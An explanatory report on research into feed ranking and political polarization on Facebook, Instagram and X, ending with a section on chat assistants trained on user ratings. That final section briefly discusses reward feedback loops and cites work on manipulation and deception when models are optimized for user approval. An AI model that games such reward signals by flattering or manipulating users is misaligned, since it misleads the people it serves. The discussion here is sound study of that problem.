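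People on the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and moved some of that time to other platforms. Guess and colleagues found that the control group spent 73 per cent more time on Facebook than the average American who uses it monthly, and the chronological group 37 per cent more, so the chronological feed cut use by about a fifth. Tech Policy Press mistakenly reports the fall as 73 per cent.

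On Facebook, the share of posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences also rose, while the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half. But the share of political posts rose from about 14 per cent in the ranked feed to about 16 per cent, and the share of posts from untrustworthy sources, about 3 per cent in the ranked feed, rose by more than two thirds. Instagram users also saw a larger share of political and untrustworthy content.

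Political posts made up a larger share of the chronological feed on Facebook than of the control group's feed, but people on the chronological feed spent less time there. If the number of posts they saw fell in proportion to that time, they saw about 9 per cent fewer political posts than the control group, but about a third more posts from untrustworthy sources.

None of this significantly changed affective polarization, issue polarization, political knowledge or the other main attitudes that Guess and colleagues measured. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for affective polarization extended about 0.03 standard deviations (s.d.) either side of the estimates, and the design could reliably detect an effect of 0.032 s.d. on either platform. If the gap in people's warmth toward the two parties has an s.d. of 25 points, 0.03 s.d. is less than one point.

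Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling their users. Judging by the experiment, people who choose a chronological feed may spend less time on the platform and see a different mix of posts, with a larger share from untrustworthy sources, but may not become less polarized within three months.

### Removing reshares

In a second experiment, the team removed reshared posts from the Facebook feeds of a random group of users for the same three months. Reshares were a natural target because Facebook had once weighted them heavily and people often use them to spread political material.

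According to IDDP's *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), people without reshares saw substantially less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. They also clicked on partisan news less often, and clicked and reacted less overall. Guess and colleagues had expected these changes to reduce polarization, but they found no significant effect on it or on any other political attitude. The confidence intervals for affective polarization were again about 0.03 standard deviations either way.

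Removing reshares lowered people's knowledge of the news by about 0.07 standard deviations within the sample, though the researchers were less sure that this would hold for all users. Because the surveys detected this small effect, careless answers are a less likely explanation for the null results on attitudes. The finding also shows a drawback of removing reshares, since people learned about current events from the same posts that spread untrustworthy material.

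### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the echo-chamber idea most directly. They first measured what American adults on Facebook saw between June and September 2020. A Meta model estimated each user's politics, and the researchers scored each page or group by the politics of its audience. For the median user, 50.4 per cent of views were of posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7 per cent were from cross-cutting ones. The rest came from sources in the middle. About one user in five got more than three quarters of what they saw from like-minded sources. Political content made up only about 7 per cent of the median user's views, and news made up about the same share.

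An experiment on 23,377 users ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. For half of them, Facebook demoted every post from a like-minded source, political or not, as strongly as it could without leaving some people with nearly empty feeds. Participants did not know which group they were in.

| Share of what participants saw | Ordinary feed | Fewer like-minded posts |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
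| Cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Sources in the middle | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| Sources that repeatedly posted misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

The average participant with the ordinary feed saw 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources. The average participant in the treatment group saw 255, with 92 from like-minded sources. Cross-cutting posts rose only from about 55 a day to 71, because most of the freed space went to sources that were neither like-minded nor cross-cutting. Many of the 51 like-minded posts removed each day were probably not about politics, but Nyhan and colleagues included them because friends' ordinary posts can also signal their politics.

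People in the treatment group engaged less with like-minded sources in total, but were more likely to engage with each like-minded post they saw. Nyhan and colleagues take this as evidence that users are inclined to seek out congenial material. Facebook's ranking could also explain it. If Facebook pushes down all like-minded posts, the ones that still reach the feed are those with the highest predicted engagement, so people would engage with them more often even if their interest in such posts had not changed. This would also explain why people engaged at a lower rate with cross-cutting posts, since the altered feed included some that would normally have ranked too low to appear.

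Surveys conducted after the election, six to thirteen weeks into the experiment and while the feeds were still altered, measured eight main outcomes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims about election misconduct. Seven of the eight estimated effects were within 0.03 s.d. of zero, and the data excluded effects larger than about 0.1 s.d. for those seven. The remaining estimate, for how consistently people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056 s.d., with a range from 0.001 to 0.111. People who saw fewer like-minded posts thus became, if anything, slightly more consistent partisans, the opposite of what the echo-chamber theory predicts. The researchers treated this estimate as a null result after adjusting for the number of tests.

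Nyhan and colleagues say that their sample could reveal an effect on affective polarization as small as 0.019 s.d. By the usual rule of thumb, about 11,700 people per group would detect only effects of 0.037 s.d. or larger. The extra precision comes from adjusting for characteristics and answers recorded before the experiment, which removes much of the variation between people that is unrelated to the feed. They also looked for effects on particular groups, such as people with extreme views or little digital skill, and none of 272 estimates was significant after correction.

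The experiment reduced like-minded posts because the team thought that increasing them would be unethical. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that the effects may not be symmetrical. Seeing fewer like-minded posts may do little to soften a person's views, even if seeing more would have hardened them.

### Separate audiences for political news

The fourth paper, *Asymmetric Ideological Segregation in Exposure to Political News on Facebook*, was observational. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023) used aggregate data on 208 million American users to compare the political news that people could have seen from their friends, pages and groups with what appeared in their feeds and what they engaged with. They found a large body of news that almost only conservatives saw, with no liberal equivalent. It included most of the stories that Meta's fact-checkers had rated false.

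They measured segregation with an index from the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro. Let pⱼ be the conservative share of the audience for item j, and let cⱼ and lⱼ be the shares of all conservative views and all liberal views that go to that item. The index is

S = Σ cⱼpⱼ − Σ lⱼpⱼ.

It is 0 if both sides see the same items in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no items in common.

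González-Bailón and colleagues reported that segregation was higher in what the ranked feed showed people than in what they could have seen, which would support the filter-bubble claim. Messing objected that the increase appeared only when they treated a whole website as one item. When they treated each story or video as an item, segregation was about the same before and after ranking.

For example, suppose conservatives divide their views equally between conservative videos on YouTube and a conservative news site, while liberals divide theirs between liberal videos on YouTube and a liberal news site. No two people on opposite sides ever see the same thing, so the index is 1 when each story or video counts separately. If YouTube counts as one item, its audience is half conservative, and the index is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5. If the feed then drops all YouTube links, perhaps because they load slowly,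 the website-level index rises to 1, although the two sides saw none of each other's material to begin with.

Messing's argument is strong, and González-Bailón and colleagues warn that analysis by website is likely to understate segregation. Messing is not neutral, since he helped write the 2015 paper, but anyone can check his argument against their published charts. The story-level data still contain some sign of filtering. Ranking slightly increased segregation for links that users and pages posted and reduced it for links from groups, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

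These comparisons start from the posts available to each user, which depend on her friends, pages and groups. Facebook also recommends all three, so a finding that ranking adds little segregation doesn't show how much those recommendations had already contributed.

### The emergency measures

Around the election, Meta temporarily changed its ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. Staff called such changes "break glass" measures. Bagchi, Grabowicz and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, But Do They?* that these measures reduced misinformation in the feeds of the control group in the chronological-feed experiment. Readers might therefore conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does, when the experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of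 the algorithm.

Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranked feed as it ran during the study, and that they had warned in their paper that the results might differ at another time or under different ranking. The estimates are valid for late 2020, but Bagchi and colleagues showed that readers should not apply them to Facebook in general.

The share of posts from untrustworthy sources was more than two thirds higher in the chronological feed than in the ranked feed. If the emergency measures did not affect the chronological feed, they would have had to cut the ranked feed's share by about two fifths to account for the whole difference. A smaller cut would account for only part of it.

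Another paper from the Meta project supports the view that the measures had a large effect. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook During the U.S. 2020 Election*, González-Bailón and colleagues (2024) traced about a billion posts that users reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. They found that misinformation spread to far fewer people in the periods of strict moderation around the election. Other things also changed in those weeks, so the timing does not prove that the moderation caused the drop.

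The measures also make the attitude results harder to generalize. Meta had removed some inflammatory falsehoods from the control group's feed, so if the ordinary algorithm polarizes people partly by showing them such material, the experiment had a smaller effect to detect. Researchers can't tell from these data how much smaller, because no group kept the unmodified feed.

### Leaving the platforms

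Deactivating an account might have more effect than small changes to its feed. In the same project, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid people to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the vote (*The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, 2024). The study covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A control group deactivated for only the first week.

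Leaving Facebook or Instagram had precisely estimated effects close to zero on affective polarization, issue polarization, turnout and belief in the legitimacy of the election. Leaving either platform reduced political participation, mainly online. Leaving Facebook may also have reduced votes for Donald Trump, but that estimate did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Secondary analyses suggested that people who left Facebook knew less general news and perhaps believed less online misinformation.

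In an earlier experiment, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, researchers paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The results appeared to show that leaving Facebook reduces polarization. Messing notes that the study's polarization index included how much news people had seen that fit their political views, which most political scientists would treat as a possible cause of polarization. Without that item, the effect was no longer statistically significant, and the study had found no significant effect on affective polarization either. The results of the 2018 and 2020 deactivation experiments are therefore more similar than their headlines suggest.

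*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports an experiment, separate from the Meta project, in which researchers asked French users to deactivate their accounts during the 2022 election. They found almost no effect on affective polarization between parties, between ideological groups, or between citizens with and without a North or sub-Saharan African immigration background. The Bayes factors ranged from 0.06 to 0.14, meaning the results were roughly 7 to 17 times more probable if deactivation had no effect than if it had the kind of effect the researchers were testing for.

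Two further papers from the Meta project appeared in 2025. In one, Allcott and colleagues removed political ads for six weeks from the feeds of some of the 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users in the study, and detected no effect on knowledge, polarization or turnout. In the other, they reported that deactivating Facebook before the election improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.06 standard deviations, and that deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.04 standard deviations. The deactivation study was therefore also sensitive enough to detect small changes, which appeared in people's mood but not in how they felt about the other party.

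Deactivation removes everything a platform does, including its ranking, so these results are harder to attribute to a weak treatment. But participants were off the platform for only weeks, near the end of a campaign, when they could also hear about politics from television, family and friends.

### What the null results leave open

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in July 2023 that the experiments added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful affective polarization. Science had published the papers under a cover that read "Wired to Split", which suggested the opposite. Messing thought both went beyond the data, since no experiment showed an effect on polarization and none was precise enough to rule out small effects that build up. Summaries for the public often lost the distinction between detecting no effect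 and showing that there is none. For example, the Niskanen Center introduced its podcast interview with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, by saying that reducing exposure to like-minded content "does not change political attitudes".

Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that affective polarization in the United States rose by about 1.1 s.d. between 1978 and 2020, or 0.026 s.d. a year. A feed that caused all of that rise would add only about 0.004 s.d. in two months, well within the experiments' confidence intervals of about ±0.03 s.d. By the same rule of thumb as before, detecting 0.004 s.d. would take about a million people per group. The experiments rule out a feed that polarizes people quickly, and large effects that wear off as soon as the feed changes back would also have shown up. But the experiments cannot rule out a feed that polarizes people slowly over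 many years.

Other evidence makes it doubtful that social media caused most of the rise in polarization. Polarization was rising in the United States well before Facebook existed, and Messing points out that it has fallen in Britain, Germany and Japan, where people also use social media. An earlier study by Boxell and colleagues found that between 1996 and 2012 polarization grew most among the groups least likely to be online. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of ranking, but they suggest that any slow effect it had was one of several causes.

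Many participants had also used Facebook for years before the experiments began. They had already chosen friends, pages and groups with the platform's help and formed opinions partly from what it showed them, and turning off an algorithm cannot undo that. Nyhan and colleagues found no difference in effects between recent and long-time users, which is mild evidence against a large cumulative effect, but they agree that researchers need longer experiments and experiments on new users.

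Finally, the comparison between groups misses anything that affects both. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, make this objection to the chronological-feed study, because ranking may change attitudes indirectly by changing what people post. The like-minded experiment altered the feeds of about 11,700 people, or one in 20,000 of the 231 million Americans who used Facebook each month, which was too few to give newspapers or politicians a reason to change their headlines.

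Some evidence suggests that publishers respond when a platform changes the ranking for everyone. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on leaked Facebook documents about the 2018 change that gave heavy weight to reshares and comments. Staff of a Polish political party had told Facebook that the new algorithm led them to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80 per cent negative. This is one party's account of its own behaviour. If American campaigns did the same, participants in both groups were reading more negative posts by 2020.

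## X: what its algorithmic feed promotes and how it changes opinions

A 2023 experiment on X, formerly Twitter, found that switching the algorithmic feed on changed people's opinions, but switching it off did not. Meta's experiments took the ranked feed away from people who had used it for years, so they could not show what happens when someone starts using one. Twitter was the first major platform to publish the formula that scores its posts, which lets outsiders compare what the formula rewards with what the feed shows.

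### The formula Twitter published in 2023

On 31 March 2023 Twitter released much of the code behind its recommender. Arvind Narayanan examined it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* and found a standard engagement-prediction system. It scores each post in the usual way, with a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of several actions:

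score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

Twitter changed the weights often and kept them outside the code, so it had to publish them separately. PostEverywhere, a company that sells social media software, has reproduced the list, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the same values for the weights it covers. A like counted 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with 75. Negative feedback, such as clicking "not interested", counted −74, and a report −369. NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* equates a reply with 27 reposts, but under these weights a reply was worth 13.5 reposts or 27 likes, so the figure may be a comparison with likes.

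Suppose the models make these predictions for one user about two posts, a friend's photo of her garden and a stranger's insult aimed at a political party. The last column gives the weights that X published in August 2026.

| Predicted action | Garden photo | Political insult | Weight, 2023 | Weight, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 10% | 3% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1% | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 1% | 4% | 13.5 | 5 |
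| "Not interested" | 0.02% | 0.3% | −74 | −43.2 |
| Report | 0.001% | 0.02% | −369 | −234 |

With the 2023 weights, the photo scores

0.050 + 0.010 + 0.135 − 0.015 − 0.004 = 0.18,

and the insult scores

0.015 + 0.010 + 0.540 − 0.222 − 0.074 = 0.27.

The insult ranks higher although the user is three times as likely to like the photo. Nearly all of the insult's score comes from replies, and the formula weights furious and grateful replies equally. If the chance of the user choosing "not interested" on the insult were 0.5 per cent instead of 0.3, it would score 0.12 and drop below the photo.

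Narayanan welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback because it lets people improve their feeds by telling the system what they don't want. He also noted that Twitter did not appear to predict how long someone would pause over a post, a signal that rewards content people stare at but would never share. But the release left out the trained models and the data behind them, which Twitter could not publish without violating users' privacy. Outsiders could see how the system combined its predictions, but not why it predicted that a particular person would reply to a particular post.

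### What X has published since

In January 2026 Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022, promised to publish the code for X's new recommender within seven days and update it monthly, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. A developer's guide to the code dates the first release to 20 January and a major update to 15 May (nisalrenuja, 2026). X says it has removed every feature that engineers designed by hand. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, now predicts engagement from the user's history. That history consists largely of reactions to posts that X's recommender chose, so the feedback loop has fewer outside influences than when engineers decided which signals mattered.

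X added the weights on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026) lists them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article on a Russian security news site. Likes and reposts have the same weights as in 2023. Replying to a post, quoting it and sending it in a private message each count 5, and following the author counts 4. Copying the post's link counts 20, the most of any common positive action. Blocking the author counts −31.2 and muting the author counts −58.8.

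The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of people who have done so. People soon divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and mistakenly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note the next day to explain the mistake. On average, a viewer is less than a thousandth as likely to report a post as to like it. At exactly a thousandth, the report term would cancel a little under half of the like term.

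With the 2026 weights, the garden photo scores 0.10 and the insult 0.05, so the photo now ranks above the insult. The weight on replies has fallen by almost two thirds since 2023, while the weights on negative reactions have fallen by about 40 per cent. The comparison is rough because the 2023 formula grouped several negative reactions together and the new one separates them. The photo still ranks higher whether the user's negative reaction is to click "not interested" or to block or mute the author.

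The new formula also rewards viewing time. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose writer traced the code with the help of AI, reports that each second a user is likely to spend on a post adds 0.004 to its score. The insult would score as high as the photo if the system expected the user to look at it for 13 seconds longer. JOPR warns that the model may rescale its predictions, so such conversions are only arithmetic on the published numbers. Still, X now uses a kind of signal that Narayanan had praised it for not using.

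X then multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. If one author has several candidate posts, the first keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5 per cent and the one after that 43.75 per cent, with a floor of 25 per cent. A separate step spreads out posts that closely resemble one another. The code also includes a form of exploration that could surface a wrongly rejected post. It can lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth place in the feed. These rules limit repetition within one page of the feed, but they don't stop the model from learning, over months, to show a person fewer subjects.

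*X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* (Kumari) reports that X let outside specialists review the code before the August release but withheld the systems that use its Grok model to predict whether a post might break its rules. X said that publishing them would help people evade the rules. In October 2026 Musk announced two further changes, which Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* describes as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. The August weights may therefore no longer accurately describe the current feed.

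### What ranking promotes

None of the published weights refers to politics, but a system that predicts engagement can still favour one side if that side's posts draw more engagement. Twitter could measure this because it kept a random group of users on a chronological feed when it introduced the ranked one in 2016. *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2022) used that group of nearly two million daily active accounts to study posts by elected politicians in seven countries. The study compared how many people a party's posts reached in the ranked and chronological groups. An amplification of 50 per cent means the posts reached 50 per cent more people with ranking than without it.

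In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Canada, it amplified the Liberals by 43 per cent and the Conservatives by 167 per cent. In the United States, ranking also favoured right-leaning news sources. The researchers found no evidence that it amplified far-left and far-right parties more than moderate ones.

The random assignment makes this good evidence that the ranked feed as a whole caused the difference in reach, but it does not show why. Right-wing politicians may have written posts that drew more replies, or their supporters may have been more active. The difference is also not evidence for or against filter bubbles, since a party can gain reach among opponents as well as supporters. The data predate Musk's purchase, so a tilt to the right on Twitter did not begin with him.

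In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about posts from both their ranked and chronological feeds. Ranking amplified emotionally charged posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and users said that such posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts chosen by the algorithm to those in the chronological feed. This is consistent with Twitter's 2023 ranking formula, in which an angry reply could raise the ranking of a post that the person replying disliked.

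The researchers then ranked the posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile material, but it also tended to favour posts that agreed with users' views, because people often say they don't want to see posts from the other side. Engagement ranking can therefore show people more posts from the other side than they would ask for, often ones that make them dislike that side more.

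A later study of 715 X users compared the two feeds with each user's answers to a questionnaire about values. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the algorithmic feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. A comparison of two feeds at one time can't support the article's claim that the feed drifts further from people's values as the algorithm gets better at reading their behaviour. Part of the mismatch is also unsurprising, because the chronological feed contains only accounts that people chose to follow. The team built a browser extension that reorders posts by stated values, but its lead researcher, Ziv Epstein, conceded that this could produce feeds that merely echo personal tastes, the same drawback that Milli and colleagues had found.

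### Switching the algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the feed changes opinions. Through the polling company YouGov, the researchers recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023 they randomly assigned each person to X's algorithmic "For you" feed or its chronological "Following" feed, and paid them to use that feed for about seven weeks. The researchers did not need X's cooperation because X offered everyone both feeds. The final survey had 4,965 respondents.

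Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants used X's default algorithmic feed and 24 per cent used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced two experiments, one on turning the algorithm on and one on turning it off. Of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, 580 were assigned to switch to the algorithmic feed and 626 to stay. Of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 were assigned to switch to the chronological feed and 1,918 to stay.

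The table shows the intention-to-treat effects in standard deviations. For the attitudes, a positive number means a move in a conservative direction.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.140 | −0.055 |
| Policy priorities | 0.111 | 0.035 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.083 | 0.000 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.123 | 0.007 |
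| All attitudes to policy and current news | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 | 0.002 |

Switching the algorithmic feed on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except the last, while switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. Switching it on also moved an index of all the policy and news questions by 0.12 s.d. (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Combining the questions guards against picking out whichever answer happened to change.

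The difference between the two groups is large compared with the uncertainty. This matters because a significant effect in only one group would not by itself prove that the groups differ. If switching the algorithmic feed off undid the effect of switching it on, the index in the second experiment should have fallen by about 0.12. The estimated change was +0.017, and its uncertainty of roughly ±0.045 rules out a fall of that size.

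The pattern is clearer in the answers themselves. The policy row gives the average share of people's chosen priorities that were issues Republicans stress, such as immigration, inflation and crime.

| Final survey | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican issues among priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
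| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on gave much the same answers as people who had been on it all along. This would be expected if the feed changes opinions within weeks and the change then lasts. It could also be partly a coincidence, because the people who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older than the others, used X more often for serious news, and were more likely to be white and to have a degree.

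### What changed in the feeds

Some participants, 784 at the start and 599 at the end, used a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. The researchers used a language model, Llama 3, to label the posts and checked its labels against human judgements.

Posts in the algorithmic feed were far more popular, with a median of 933 likes against 40 in the chronological feed. Conservative posts rose from 14.6 to 17.1 per cent of the feed and liberal posts from 32.0 to 33.0 per cent, so liberal posts were still about twice as common. Posts by political activists rose from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent, with gains for activists on both sides. The share from news organizations changed most, falling from 26.7 to 11.3 per cent, and entertainment accounts gained most of the space this freed.

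Conservative posts made up 9.3 per cent of political posts in Democrats' algorithmic feeds and 5.4 per cent in their chronological feeds, so by that measure the algorithm slightly widened their exposure. For Republicans and Independents together, the conservative share was 54.2 per cent in the algorithmic feed and 52.4 per cent in the chronological one. The algorithm also showed both groups more posts from activists on their own side, so neither "filter bubble" nor its opposite describes the change well.

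Opinions shifted mostly among Republicans and Independents, although the algorithm had increased the share of conservative content more for Democrats. The sample is too small to be sure that the shift differed by party. If it did, the amount of conservative content alone does not explain it. Republicans and Independents may have been more receptive to the same messages, or the loss of ordinary news reports may have affected them more.

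### Accounts that people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm's effects last because it changes whom people follow. They collected the names of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Of these participants, 556 had started on the chronological feed. In that group, 11.7 per cent of those who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who did not. Those who switched it on were also more likely to follow conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. People who switched the algorithm off followed much the same accounts as before.

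A chronological feed shows posts only from followed accounts, so it can be used to measure how those new follows would affect what people see without the algorithm. The extension recorded both feeds for everyone who used it. After seven weeks with the algorithm on, people had chronological feeds in which the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points (60 per cent) higher than in the chronological feeds of those who had never switched. Switching the algorithm off made no such difference. This suggests that someone who turns off X's algorithm after years of use still follows the accounts it led her to, so much of its influence on her feed remains.

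This is a feedback loop that runs through the user's own choices, and it could help explain why removing the ranked feed had no measurable effect on long-time Facebook users. The 60 per cent figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 2.6 to 15.5 percentage points, or roughly 17 to 100 per cent. If people who started on the chronological feed were as likely as others to use the extension, the figure is based on around 145 people.

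The new follows are also too few to account for the whole change in opinion. The share of people following any conservative account rose by 3.7 percentage points. If only those people had changed their minds, each would have had to move by more than three standard deviations to shift the average by 0.12 standard deviations. This count misses anyone who already followed conservative accounts and added more, but much of the effect probably came from what people saw in the algorithmic feed.

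### How well the result holds up

Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so Gauthier and colleagues infer that its effects last by combining results from two groups, one that began using the algorithmic feed and another that stopped. When they reweighted each group to resemble the other in age, education and other recorded traits, starting and stopping still had different effects. They acknowledge that unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control, could lead someone both to choose a chronological feed and to react more strongly to losing it.

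Another difficulty is that most people on the chronological feed had probably used the algorithmic one before, since it is X's default. If the algorithm's effects last, it should already have influenced them. They may have left it too quickly for that, or the algorithm may have changed after Musk bought the company. Either way, the experiment shows the effect of returning to an algorithmic feed in mid-2023, not of using one for the first time.

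Participants knew which feed they had, and the researchers relied on most of them to report whether they had stayed on it. About 85 per cent said they had done so always or most of the time. Among those with the extension, whose settings the researchers could see, the figure was 89 per cent. Poor compliance is more likely to have hidden an effect than created one.

About 18 per cent of people who completed the opening survey did not complete the final one, and those who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to drop out. The researchers calculated how far the results could move if the dropouts were unusual, and concluded that dropout does not explain them. Sample size is a bigger concern. With 580 people switching on the algorithmic feed, the study could reliably detect effects of about 0.12 s.d. or more, almost exactly the size of the effect it found. Estimates that only just clear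 such a threshold tend to shrink in replications, and nobody has yet reported a replication of this study.

Four independent academics commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), and all considered it rigorous. Belén Laspra, of the University of Oviedo, thought its most important contribution was the idea that early exposure has lasting effects because it changes whom people follow. Ramón Salaverría, of the University of Navarra, pointed out that a seven-week study can't show the effects of years of exposure. Celia Díaz Catalán, of the Complutense University of Madrid, noted that the study included only people who already used X often, so it can't show how the algorithm affects new users.

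Walter Quattrociocchi, of Sapienza University of Rome, attributes the conservative tilt to the algorithm promoting whatever draws attention, which in the United States in 2023 happened to be more conservative. He thinks the same design could push opinion the other way elsewhere. Huszár's results support the view that engagement ranking can produce a tilt without any instruction to do so, but the tilt was to the right in six of seven countries, which suggests that the direction is not arbitrary. Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects may depend on the platform owner's preferences. Their data show what the algorithm promoted but not why, so they can't distinguish this explanation from Quattrociocchi's.

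### Reordering hostile posts

Seven weeks on a different feed did not change partisanship or affective polarization, but *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) reports an experiment that changed people's feelings about the other party in ten days. The 1,256 participants used X during the 2024 US presidential campaign with a browser extension that reordered the algorithmic feed as it loaded. A language model identified posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. The extension moved those posts down for some participants and up for others. The academics who worked with Meta had considered it unethical to show people more like-minded content in their own test.

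People who saw fewer hostile posts became warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more became colder. Each change was a little over 2 points on a 0–100 scale, with no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans. If the scale has a standard deviation of 25 points, that is about 0.08 s.d., or roughly three years of the long-run rise in American affective polarization. Ten days is too short to show whether the effect would grow, level off or fade.

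Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about parties are less likely than views on current events to change over short periods. That can't be the whole explanation, since Piccardi's team changed those feelings in less time. The 2023 study was large enough to detect a shift of 0.08 s.d., because its estimates for partisanship and affective polarization were accurate to within about 0.04. However, it combined the two in one measure, which will move less than people's warmth towards the other side because it includes which party they support.

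The more important difference is that Piccardi's team altered only the posts most likely to make people dislike their opponents, whereas switching from one X feed to the other changes many things at once. Hostile posts are also common in both X feeds. Suppose that removing nearly all hostile posts warms people toward their opponents by 2 points, and that the algorithmic feed has a fifth more of these posts than the chronological feed. Switching back to the chronological feed would then remove only about a sixth of the hostile posts and warm people by about a third of a point, or little more than 0.01 s.d. Neither Gauthier's experiment nor Meta's could have detected an effect that small.

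The two results are therefore compatible. Hostile posts can make people colder towards the other party, and engagement ranking promotes such posts, but the hostility it adds may be too small to show up in an experiment that compares whole feeds. Piccardi's team did not compare X's ranking with a feed that lacks it, so their experiment supports the claim that a feed's content matters but does not show how much of that content is due to the algorithm. A platform could use the same method to rank hostile posts lower while still ranking everything else by engagement.

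## Chat assistants trained on users' ratings: GPT-4o's April 2025 update and later experiments

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT writes each reply itself instead of ranking existing posts. But developers train assistants partly on what people approve of, and approval can mislead training much as clicks can mislead a ranker. Dario Amodei and colleagues described the general problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), years before chat assistants became popular. They listed ways in which a system can score highly on its objective while defeating the objective's purpose, including feedback loops.

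Their example is an advertising system that displays popular ads in larger type. Larger type attracts more clicks, which make the ad look even more popular. A brief, chance rise in popularity can therefore make an ad permanently dominant, and clicks stop measuring which ads are useful. Larger type distorts clicks much as a high position did on YouTube's page, so the system would need a similar correction.

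Amodei and colleagues treated this as a special case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. They thought developers could often catch such loops in simple systems, in testing or after bad results, but that the problem might get worse as objectives grew more complicated.

### How ratings train an assistant

Developers usually finish training an assistant with reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. One common signal comes from a reward model. People compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give each reply a number, r, that reproduces their choices. It predicts that people will prefer reply A to reply B with probability

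σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ is the S-shaped function that turned interest into a click probability in the model by Jiang and colleagues. For each comparison, training reduces the loss

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

which is large when the reward model gave the rejected reply the higher score.

If reply A scores 1.0 and reply B scores 0.8, the reward model predicts that 55 per cent of people will prefer A. The loss is 0.60 when someone picks A and 0.80 when someone picks B. Over many comparisons, the gap between the scores settles where the predicted share matches the actual share. If seven people in ten pick A, the gap settles at about 0.85. Training uses only people's choices, so if they favour replies that agree with them, the reward model will give those replies higher scores.

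People using a chat product rarely compare two replies. They click thumbs up or thumbs down on one, and this costs the developer nothing to collect, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out. A developer can turn these clicks into a second signal and add it to the first:

total = main reward + w × thumbs-up score.

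X's ranking formula has the same form, with predicted likes and replies in place of thumbs.

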